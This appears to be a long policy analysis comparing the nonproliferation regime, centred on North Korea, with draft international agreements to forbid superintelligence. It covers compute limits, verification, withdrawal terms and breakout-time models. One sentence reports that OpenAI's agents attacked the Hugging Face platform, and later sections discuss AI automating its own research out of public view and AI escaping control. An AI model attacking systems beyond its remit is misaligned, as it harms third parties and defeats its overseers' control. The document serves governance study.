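The Security Council imposed its first sanctions five days after the 2006 test. They had limited effect for a decade, partly because China, North Korea's main trading partner, did not want its neighbour to collapse. Much tougher resolutions in 2016 and 2017 banned North Korea's main exports, including coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles, and limited its fuel imports. China's recorded imports from North Korea fell by almost 90% in 2018.

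These sanctions mattered to the North Korean government. At the Hanoi summit in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle at least part of Yongbyon if President Trump lifted most of the sanctions imposed since 2016. Trump refused because North Korea would have kept its other plants and its weapons. The sanctions gave the United States something to bargain with, but they never stopped the weapons programme. This fits Miller's finding that sanctions mainly deter states that depend on the United States, and do so before those states start a weapons programme. North Korea had little trade with the United States to lose and had already chosen to endure sanctions.

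Enforcement of the sanctions weakened after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and came to need North Korean weapons. A UN panel of experts had monitored the sanctions since 2009 and published evidence of smuggling, cyber theft and arms sales. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen members of the Security Council voted for renewal and China abstained. The panel, which had begun to report on suspected arms shipments to Russia, closed at the end of April.

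The sanctions have no expiry date and remain in force. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team in October 2024, but it lacks the panel's UN mandate. The Council's sanctions committee still exists, but it had no chair in the summer of 2026 because Council members could not agree how to share out such posts for the year, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

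### The position at the end of 2026

SIPRI estimates that North Korea may have about 60 assembled warheads and enough material for at least 30 more, according to DW. Sixty warheads would be about half of one per cent of the 12,187 counted worldwide in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). In August 2026, South Korea's defence minister gave a range of 80 to 120, but he attributed it to private research organisations and said the government could not confirm it (Shim, 2026, *North Korea’s Kim urges wider tactical nuclear weapons deployment on facility tour*).

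The stock will probably grow. In June Kim visited a new plant and promised to expand the country's nuclear forces "at an exponential rate", according to ABC News' *North Korea unveils another nuclear plant* (2026). The IAEA identified the plant as a second enrichment building at Yongbyon by comparing satellite images with photographs in North Korean state media. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026) reports that the building has room for up to 28 groups of linked centrifuges. Another enrichment facility, at Kangson near Pyongyang, showed signs of starting up in January, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*.

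A September 2022 law sets out when North Korea would use nuclear weapons. It permits a first strike if the leadership believes an attack is imminent, and orders an automatic strike if an enemy endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. It also promises not to share nuclear weapons or transfer the technology, much as Article I of the NPT does. North Korea has thus adopted part of the nonproliferation norm for other countries while rejecting it for itself. Kim said the law made the country's nuclear status irreversible, and in 2023 North Korea wrote that status into its constitution.

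Russia and North Korea signed a mutual defence treaty in June 2024, and North Korean troops joined the fighting against Ukraine later that year. SIPRI (2026) lists North Korea as a party to that war in 2025. Russia had voted for every round of UN sanctions up to 2017, but in September 2024 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called North Korea's denuclearization a "closed issue".

Many other governments still demand that North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. The United States, South Korea and Japan did so together in September 2026. North Korea's foreign minister, Choe Son Hui, replied that her country was "unchanged in its will to keep nuclear weapons forever" (Hou, *North Korea slams ‘unrealistic’ calls for denuclearization by US, ROK, Japan*, 2026). The G7 foreign ministers called for "complete denuclearization" in November. Choe described North Korea's possession of nuclear weapons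 as proof of the G7's "strategic failure" (The Korea Times, *N. Korean FM slams G7 nations' call for denuclearization*, 2026).

The demand for denuclearization is disappearing from texts that need wider agreement. The last draft at the 2026 NPT review conference no longer expressed concern about North Korea's programme or mentioned the denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula, according to Geo News (2026). On 19 November Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their declaration did not mention the Korean Peninsula either, although Chinese state television said they had discussed it (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to hold dialogue on nuclear risks*). They set no timetable for the dialogue (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

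Kim did not publicly answer Trump's offer to meet during the same trip. Trump said Kim had not ignored him and that the timing was wrong, according to ABP Live's *Kim Jong Un Visits Nuclear Facilities*. Days later Kim toured more nuclear sites and said he would treat any attempt to deny North Korea's nuclear status as a declaration of war. The South Korean professor Lim Eul-chul told Reuters that Kim had not ruled out talks but would now accept them only as talks between two nuclear states.

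### Did the norm fail?

The norm clearly failed to stop North Korea. The country broke its safeguards agreement, kept what it gained, and left the treaty when inspectors questioned it too closely. Its government has outlasted Saddam Hussein's in Iraq, which had no bomb when the United States invaded in 2003. It has also outlasted Muammar Gaddafi's in Libya, which gave up its weapons programme that year and fell to rebels with NATO air support in 2011. North Korean officials have cited both cases as reasons to keep their weapons.

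One argument for the norm is that inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months of their first visit, which led to the negotiations that froze plutonium production for eight years. North Korea also took almost 21 years after joining the treaty to test a bomb, and it has endured decades of isolation and poverty for the sake of its arsenal. Most importantly, the other members stayed in the treaty. South Korea and Japan, which are within range of North Korean missiles and could build their own bombs, have not done so.

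The norm explains only part of their restraint, because the American alliance protects both countries. But alliances do not explain why no other state outside American protection has copied North Korea. The expense and North Korea's isolation probably deterred many governments, and few of them had a serious nuclear programme to finish.

Detection was also less complete than the 1992 discovery suggests. American intelligence suspected the enrichment programme by 2002, but outsiders did not see a working enrichment plant until 2010, when North Korea showed one to Hecker. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer who helped negotiate the 1992 safeguards agreement, told NK News that North Korea probably still has "residual angst" about the agency because it was caught. She thought the country was unlikely to invite inspectors back voluntarily but might accept them as part of a wider deal.

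Such a deal would probably have to leave North Korea with some of its weapons at first. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, argues that under a step-by-step approach the IAEA and the main governments will have to accept that some nuclear material will go unverified. Limits on a growing arsenal would be worth having, but each such arrangement makes the breach look more normal. Other governments may conclude that a state that holds out long enough can negotiate limits on its arsenal instead of giving it up.

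So far, governments have accepted North Korea's arsenal in practice but not recognised it in law. They plan their defences around it and negotiate with North Korea, while most still demand that it give up the weapons. The demand has some value even if nobody expects North Korea to comply, because it preserves the legal basis for sanctions and denies North Korea the status it wants.

### The same problems in an AI agreement

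An AI agreement would also be hard to enforce, probably harder than the NPT. North Korea's artillery deterred the United States from attacking in 1994, and the countries most likely to attempt superintelligence already have nuclear weapons, which are a stronger deterrent. A member could also use its time inside an agreement to build data centres and train researchers, then leave with both, so the terms of exit would matter even more than they do in the NPT. Detection would be less reliable, because a better training method leaves no physical samples to test. Other governments have had twenty years to adjust to North Korea's bomb, but they could adjust to a breach of an AI agreement only if the breach left them able to respond.

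## Draft agreements that would forbid superintelligence

The fullest draft agreement against superintelligence is meant to close several gaps that the nuclear cases exposed. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leading figures wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published it in November 2025. The draft has fifteen articles, each with a commentary that gives the drafters' reasons and lists precedents, many of them from nuclear arms control. Scher and colleagues later published the main argument, without the articles, in the proceedings of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

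*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is another version of MIRI's draft agreement. It sets the same limits on training but has a different governing body. MIRI's version has an executive council of the United States and China, which acts only when both agree. The treaty version has a fifteen-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, which decides most things by majority. It also says that its drafters are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. Both versions describe their numbers as guesses.

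### The central clause beside Article II

Article I of the draft forbids any party to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence. It has the same role as Article II of the NPT but forbids much more.

| Point | NPT, Article II | MIRI draft, Article I |
|---|---|---|
| States bound | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Every party |
| Main prohibition | Receiving, manufacturing or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons | Developing or deploying superintelligence |
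| "Seek" | Only seeking help with manufacture | Seeking superintelligence itself |
| Earlier steps | Not mentioned | Forbidden if they materially advance toward superintelligence |
| Private companies | Not mentioned | Each party must stop them |
| States outside the agreement | Not mentioned | Parties must assist, or not impede, reasonable measures to stop them |

The word "seek" makes the attempt a breach, even if it fails. By contrast, a state that seeks a bomb without help breaches Article II only when it starts to manufacture one, whatever counts as starting. Scher and colleagues note that many AI companies openly aim to build systems that surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. Under their clause, a company's mission statement could be evidence that its government was allowing a breach.

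To enforce a ban on seeking superintelligence, outsiders would have to prove what someone intends, which is the difficulty Joyner raises with the broad reading of Article II. The draft's definitions therefore require the parties to assume that a developer is trying to build superintelligence if it exceeds the training limits without permission. This replaces evidence about purpose with a measurement, much as the uranium limits did in the 2015 deal with Iran. Below the training limits there is no such presumption, so governments would still have to argue about intentions.

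The NPT's negotiators left out a ban on preparing to manufacture weapons, but the MIRI draft includes something close to one. Its drafters reasoned that nobody knows which step toward superintelligence would be the last. A company might train a superintelligence without meaning to, whereas no government assembles a nuclear weapon by accident. The drafters therefore put the barrier at an early step, on one of the lower rungs of Myrdal's ladder.

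Unlike the NPT, the draft has no recognised possessors, so every party makes the same promise. But the agreement would still work unequally in practice. In the MIRI version, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any sizeable training run in any member country, and either government can veto a change to the rules. Companies could also keep using their existing models. The drafters count between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had taken more computing power to train than the agreement would allow for a new one. A country without such a model could not train its own. The treaty version spreads power more widely, but reserves five seats for the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

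The clause on companies settles the question Egypt raised in 1967 by requiring each government to prevent forbidden work by anyone under its jurisdiction. States outside the agreement would fare much worse than states outside the NPT do. Only parties could own the chips and chip-making equipment that might lead to superintelligence, and parties would normally refuse to sell either to anyone else. Access to chips would therefore be one of the main reasons to sign.

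### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft measures training compute in FLOP, the number of individual calculations. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (a trillion trillion). For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and data, use only methods from an approved list, and wait for permission. Smaller runs would need no approval. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. Many of those models are free to download and so could not be recalled, but governments could still try to stop developers from improving them much.

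These limits are below the amount of computation leading developers had already used to train models, so they would do more than hold training at its existing scale. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The drafters cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits so low that navies had to scrap existing warships.

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, the prohibited level. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s would reach the prohibited level in a little over a day, and 100,000 in under three hours. Monthly inspections would come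 too late to stop such a run, so the draft requires continuous monitoring on site.

Scher and colleagues considered a stricter plan that would destroy the chips and close the factories that make them. A country that broke such an agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They decided against it because existing models are useful and need chips to run. Instead, they accept a shorter breakout time, which is the time between deciding to build superintelligence and having it, and rely on monitoring to expose the attempt. The NPT's drafters made a similar choice when they let states keep enrichment plants.

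A limit on hardware alone would soon become ineffective, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The draft therefore also restricts research that would greatly increase the general abilities of AI or reduce the computing power that training needs, research on spreading training across many sites, and the design of more efficient chips. Where the agreement bans such research outright, it would also ban funding, teaching or publishing it. The treaty version goes further and restricts any improvement in training methods that makes AI more capable or more efficient, as well as research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The MIRI version is easier to defend because it exempts research on particular applications, but officials would have to judge what counts as "materially" advancing toward superintelligence.

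The drafters say restricting research is normally a bad idea but think this case is an exception. They cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as their American precedent. It makes information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. Courts have not settled whether that rule violates the constitutional protection of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on teaching and publishing computer science would affect many more people and would almost certainly end up in court.

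All these limits depend on a judgement from August 2025 that AI models at the time could do little by themselves to bring superintelligence closer. If existing models could do useful AI research, inspectors would also have to watch what those models did every day, which Scher and colleagues describe as more invasive and perhaps impossible. The judgement needs checking again because OpenAI's mathematical results of 2026 make it less certain, although solving open problems in mathematics is different from designing a better AI system.

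### Checking and enforcing the rules

At declared sites, inspectors would use cameras and measure how much power the chips drew and how much data passed between them. They could also rerun some of a company's declared work to see whether they got the same result. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could prevent training but still let finished models run by requiring slow cables. If inspectors still could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

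New chips would be fairly easy to track because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes one of the machines required. Taiwan is not a recognised party to the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, and the drafters suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

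Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The draft gives governments 120 days to find and declare every group of chips above the limit, but in the paper's own timetable the smallest groups take until the second year. A missed group of 16 chips would matter little by itself, but many such groups working together could matter a lot, so the draft restricts research on training across many sites.

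The agreement would rely mostly on people to monitor research. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in companies. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to follow a large share of them. Secrecy clauses in employment contracts would not bind whistleblowers, and other members would have to offer them asylum. A member that punished a whistleblower, as Israel punished Mordechai Vanunu, would violate the agreement.

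Inspections of undeclared sites are a weak point in the MIRI version. The host government would have to open a site within 24 hours of the council's request. But the council would have to agree unanimously to make the request, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The treaty version needs only a majority. The MIRI drafters expect the two governments to also rely on their own intelligence services, and the agreement would forbid each to interfere with the other's satellites and similar monitoring methods.

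The draft would let any party take "protective actions" if diplomacy and sanctions failed. These range from cyberattacks on a project to seizing its chips or bombing its data centre. They must be proportionate, come as a last resort and stop once the threat is over. The attacking state must publish its reasons, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. Other parties promise not to treat the attack as aggression. The precedents cited include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the strikes of June 2025.

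The Iranian precedent is awkward because governments disagreed bitterly about those strikes and Iran stopped admitting inspectors to the sites. An explicit rule might reduce such disputes among members, who would have accepted it in advance. But it could not bind a country that never joined, and that country would keep its ordinary legal protection against attack. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but states have long disagreed about whether that right allows a strike before any armed attack. Between the United States and China, the threat of a strike would be only as believable as any other threat between nuclear powers.

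### A training run for medicine

Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit, and says the model will design drugs and help doctors diagnose patients. The run would take about three and a half days on 10,000 H100s. Whether the agreement allows the run depends on how it defines what it forbids.

The draft defines superintelligence as any AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Before the training run, nobody could say with confidence whether the medical model would fit that definition. Afterward, tests might reveal dangerous abilities, but a clean result would not prove that the model had none, and conclusive proof would come too late to be useful. A developer could therefore find out that it had built superintelligence only after doing so. If this definition stood alone, the company could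 honestly deny that it was seeking superintelligence, and its government would have no good grounds to stop it.

The run is three times the compute limit, so the agreement forbids it, and inspectors need only know how many chips the company is using and for how long. But the agreement would forbid the run even if the model learned only the shapes of proteins. A useful and harmless project would be stopped, and the company would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

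To avoid this, the draft allows exceptions, including for medical technology. The head of the agreement's technical body would have to consider the project safe, and the United States or China could still veto it. In the treaty version, two thirds of the council would have to approve. Granting exceptions means judging a project's purpose, which the compute limit was supposed to make unnecessary. This is still an improvement on Foster's test, because the developer has to make its case before the run and inspectors can look at the code and the training data.

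Their decision should be easy if the data consist of protein sequences and scans. A model that discusses symptoms with doctors is much harder to judge, because it needs the same broad knowledge, fluent language and good reasoning as a general-purpose model, and calling it medical does not restrict what it learns. The company might do better to adapt an existing model with less than 10²³ FLOP of extra training, which the draft allows with approval.

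Now suppose the company's engineers discover how to train the same model with one three-hundredth of the calculations. The run falls to 10²² FLOP, which 16 chips could complete in about a week without anyone's permission. The model is as capable as before, but the compute limit no longer applies to it. Only the ban on research could prevent this, and that ban is the hardest part of the agreement to check. The compute limit therefore depends on the research ban, even though the limit itself is the easiest part to measure.

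A third option is to forbid particular abilities. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives examples such as copying itself without help, doing a large share of today's intellectual work, or carrying out cyberattacks at a certain level. Such a rule would target the danger more directly, and Scher and colleagues say they would prefer it. They use computing power instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and a model that can be tested already exists. It is therefore reasonable for them to combine two definitions, using the outcome to explain the agreement's purpose and the compute limit to decide particular cases, even though some of those decisions will be wrong.

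### Leaving the agreement, and ending it

The draft's withdrawal clause borrows the NPT's wording about extraordinary events and supreme interests, but it makes leaving much harder. A state would have to give twelve months' notice instead of the NPT's three. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it would still face protective actions if it worked toward superintelligence.

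Scher and colleagues had North Korea in mind, and these terms would make it unlawful for a state to leave with what it had built as a member. But a government that leaves because it wants superintelligence is unlikely to dismantle its data centres first. The commentary mentions stronger measures. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips, or all new chips could need regular permission from several governments to keep working. The parties could also keep important equipment in third countries. The draft includes none of these measures, although any of them would probably restrain a departing state more than a longer notice period.

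In a July 2026 paper, Finke asks what should happen if an agreement succeeds. Most proposed limits on AI are meant to be temporary, because a permanent ban would give up the benefits of better AI. Finke looked at earlier treaties on weapons and the environment, including the NPT, and found that none specified an achievement that would end the treaty. Their exit terms are mainly for states that want to leave early. The MIRI draft has the same gap. The paper containing it suggests conditions for lifting the ban, such as several years of success in making AI systems reliably do what people intend, but the draft's articles specify only that the agreement has unlimited duration.

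Finke distinguishes conditions for relaxing the limits, such as by raising the compute cap, from conditions for ending the agreement. A good condition should reflect the real risk, be easy to verify, leave governments some freedom to change their minds, and have worked in earlier treaties. These aims conflict. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but AI may be no safer by then, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. A panel of experts could assess the actual danger, but governments might not accept its verdict.

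People would also try to manipulate any condition. AI companies would work to satisfy its wording whether or not the danger had passed, and opponents of AI could stage incidents to keep the limits in place. Finke describes a test of safeguards against misuse that gave a misleadingly good result. In about 3,000 hours of trying, no hired tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Governments that had made the first result their condition would have relaxed the limits too soon.

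Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This design gives governments time to learn before they commit. But a government that wants to resume development could apparently reject both the conditions and the extension. The NPT avoided this problem by letting a majority of its parties decide in 1995 how long to extend it.

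Finke would also let a state withdraw with four months' notice, a third of what the MIRI draft requires. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement might suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up. Developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, so members would need to be free to respond within that time. Scher and colleagues worry more that a member might leave in order to race, in which case the others would need a long warning. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would recommend no withdrawal clause at all. The better choice therefore depends on whether the members can keep chips away from everyone else.

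### The general-purpose objection

Critics of the nuclear model argue that a ban suits nuclear weapons much better than AI. The NPT's bargain was possible because a power station and a warhead are different objects, and a state that has the first must do visible work to build the second. AI has no such division, since the same model can write software for a bank or an army, or help design the next model, without being rebuilt. Private companies have also already sold AI products to millions of customers. On this view, an agreement would either exempt so much that it failed or restrict a large part of the economy.

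The drafters reply that their limits apply to the scale of training whatever its purpose, so they do not try to separate civil from military AI. Everyone may keep using existing models. Their controls also begin with hardware, which is much less general than software. An ordinary business can use AI without owning thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make those chips.

The draft agreements also have good precedents for regulating private companies. The United States government permanently stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant in the country, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without an inspector present. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 requiring private companies to comply. Under the draft, companies could keep their data centres and continue to sell access to their existing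 models.

Another objection is that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider the alternative worse, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, between one and ten people might end up controlling it. That argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence is a real prospect, since anyone who doubts it would see no benefit in the added surveillance.

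The replies about private ownership are convincing, since governments already inspect companies for much smaller dangers. The objection that AI is general-purpose is harder to answer. The drafters show how governments could run a ban without dividing civil from military AI, but only by giving up better models of every kind, including ones that might cure diseases. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify giving these up, and say that many experts put the risk at around that level. Someone who put it at one in ten thousand could reject the agreement even if they found no fault in its details.

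### What governments have agreed

Neither the United States nor China has accepted limits of this kind. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which would meet by November according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promised to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

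The American name for the talks, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, does not mean that the United States and China are negotiating about superintelligence in the sense used in the MIRI draft. President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general. China's statement calls the same talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims in a speech in New York in November. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also expected each side to be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* adds that Trump and Xi were due to advance the dialogue when they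 met in Shenzhen that month. None of the announced terms limits training, chips or research.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt their whole agreement at once, and they sketch a path to it in stages. Secure channels between American and Chinese officials and advance notice of major training runs come early, while negotiated limits come only in the third stage. The incident channel fits the early part of that path, but the two governments have not announced any arrangement for advance notice of training runs. Either government could use the incident channel to warn the other after something has gone wrong, but neither would learn from it what the other was about to build.

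## How close an AI developer may come to the line

The draft agreements would keep developers far below superintelligence. A looser agreement could treat developers the way other governments treat Japan, which keeps the means to make a nuclear bomb while inspectors check that it isn't making one. The AI equivalent would be a company or state that has enough chips, skilled staff and near-frontier models to attempt superintelligence, but promises not to and lets outsiders check.

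### The means without the promise

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most evidence that they are acquiring the means to build superintelligence, but neither has promised not to build it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. That would be a large step towards recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better one, which helps build the next. OpenAI writes that it should not necessarily pursue this quickly, and that it will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. It paused part of its training in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But OpenAI decides for itself when its safeguards are too weak, so its commitment is much looser than a treaty obligation.

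Anthropic has called for a verifiable way for companies in several countries to slow or pause AI development together. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, it argues that a company that paused alone would only change who leads. Anthropic's restraint therefore depends on whether other companies also hold back.

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, has set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement and wants to achieve it without brute-force scaling. An agreement that covered only very large training runs might miss such a developer, even though the company has announced its aim.

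### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic measures how far AI has automated its AI research and development with an index that uses a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. At level 3, an AI system does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, no person is involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, led 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

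OpenAI uses a different measure, the number of agent-workdays per human workday, which was 3.1 in its research organisation by mid-August. It says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced.

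Companies have good reason to be cautious about such figures. Anthropic compiled its index from internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, while a typical employee in a survey of 130 estimated a fourfold gain in output. Anthropic thinks these numbers probably overstate the true gain. OpenAI also expects overall progress to lag behind its measures, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

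None of these measures shows self-sustaining acceleration, in which each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner, without extra people or chips. Outside evidence suggests that this has not happened. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank RAND, finds that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. It also finds it unclear how much AI is speeding up research, because companies do not report this systematically.

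METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. It agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone. It also relied on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key area, so much of the reassurance comes from an absence of reports about systems that companies use in private. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* does not cover the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

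### Why breakout time is harder to state

Analysts could calculate how soon Iran might have enough material for a bomb, but nobody knows how much of any resource a developer needs to build superintelligence. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that developers cannot tell before training a system what it will be able to do. They also have no reliable test of whether a system could drive dangerous AI development by itself. Governments might recognise the point of no return only after they had passed it. Barnett works at MIRI and helped write its draft agreement.

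The answer also depends heavily on the endpoint. A developer with 10,000 H100 chips could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in a little over a day. OpenAI scheduled about eighteen months, from September 2026, to build an automated researcher. There is no comparable estimate of the time needed to build superintelligence.

The last step also doesn't have to be a separate act. Japan would have to take plutonium out of inspected stores and make a warhead before it had a bomb, but an AI company could move from level 4 to level 5 by having people intervene less often, using the same chips in the same building. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a blog essay, argues that the automation of AI research probably won't happen in one recognisable event and will take place almost entirely out of public view. METR similarly criticises Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research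 substantially before automating all of it.

Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that a developer has stepped back from the line. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons and let inspectors check the material, but an AI company could not prove that it had deleted every copy of a model. Barnett points out that the weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, and that ordinary training leaves many copies. A hidden copy would still be useful, because a model that needed 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few.

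### How a pause becomes less stable

Breakout has a clearer endpoint when two countries have agreed to pause, because a cheater then has to reach the level where its rival stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long this would take. The leader starts six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumes development, it advances through its own research and by copying the leader, and copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month.

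Copying slows down as the gap narrows, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mainly through its own research. If that research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time in months is

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops. With u at about 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead, which is how a six-month lead gives the leader twelve months.

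In the full model, the follower's own research speeds up over time. Computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause, and research capacity grows with its square root, so it doubles every year. Better models also make research more productive. To keep its lead, the leader must detect a breach and restart its own programme before the follower catches up:

detection time + restart time < catch-up time

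The only exception is a pause that ends on schedule before the follower can catch up.

The catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after one year of compliance and 5.74 months after two. It falls because a country that cheats later starts with more computing power, even though the gap in capability has not changed. If inspectors needed ten months to discover a breach, they would be in time for one that began on the first day of the pause but too late for one that began a year later.

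The twelve months are an input. Gan took both that figure and the six-month lead from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the model's copying rate to reproduce them. This implies that copying supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress, which nobody has measured. The follower's own research is worth only what 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would produce. A stronger rival would catch up much sooner, even if it also started six months behind:

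| Follower | Catch-up time at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% of initial progress from copying (main case) | 12.0 months | 8.61 months | 5.74 months |
| 41% from copying | 7.6 months | 4.61 months | 2.60 months |
| No copying, but keeps pace through its own research | 6.0 months | 3.26 months | 1.71 months |
| No copying, with the leader's computing power | 4.4 months | 2.37 months | 1.22 months |

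Other assumptions matter less. The main case assumes 18 months of full-speed progress between AI that automates software engineering for machine learning and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Doubling that period raises the catch-up time after two years only slightly, from 5.74 to 5.80 months.

Gan also asks when both governments would choose to comply. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. If inspectors have a 32 per cent chance of catching a breach in time, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5, the same as complying. Deterrence can therefore work in theory even though a government that cheated would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

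As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors need to work faster to keep the same chance of detection, which costs more. After 18.9 months in the main case, the cost exceeds what the countries gain from cooperation. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would last 10.9 months. Gan says there is no evidence to guide some of the national values behind these results, so the figures are not forecasts of how long a treaty would survive.

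It is also uncertain whether being overtaken would be decisive. In the model's main case, a leader that ignored the breach and waited out the full 36-month pause would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger comes from what a rival could do while temporarily ahead.

The shrinking catch-up time is a good reason to limit the growth of computing power as well as its use. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. With no growth, the catch-up time would be longer still and would not shrink during the pause. Under the system Barnett describes, new chips would go only to monitored data centres, but the total number of chips could keep growing, and a government that broke the agreement might seize them.

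### A fixed limit becomes looser

Better training methods also weaken a fixed limit on training compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same compute can do what would have taken 9 times as much at the start. If they become six times as efficient each year, it can do what would have taken 36 times as much.

To keep permitted models from becoming more capable, governments would have to keep lowering the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. After two years, it would have to be about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP at the slower rate, or 2.8 × 10²² at the faster one. The draft also lets anyone use up to 10²² FLOP without permission. If the limits never changed, a training run of that size could match what 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today after about 4.2 years at the slower rate, or 2.6 years at the faster one.

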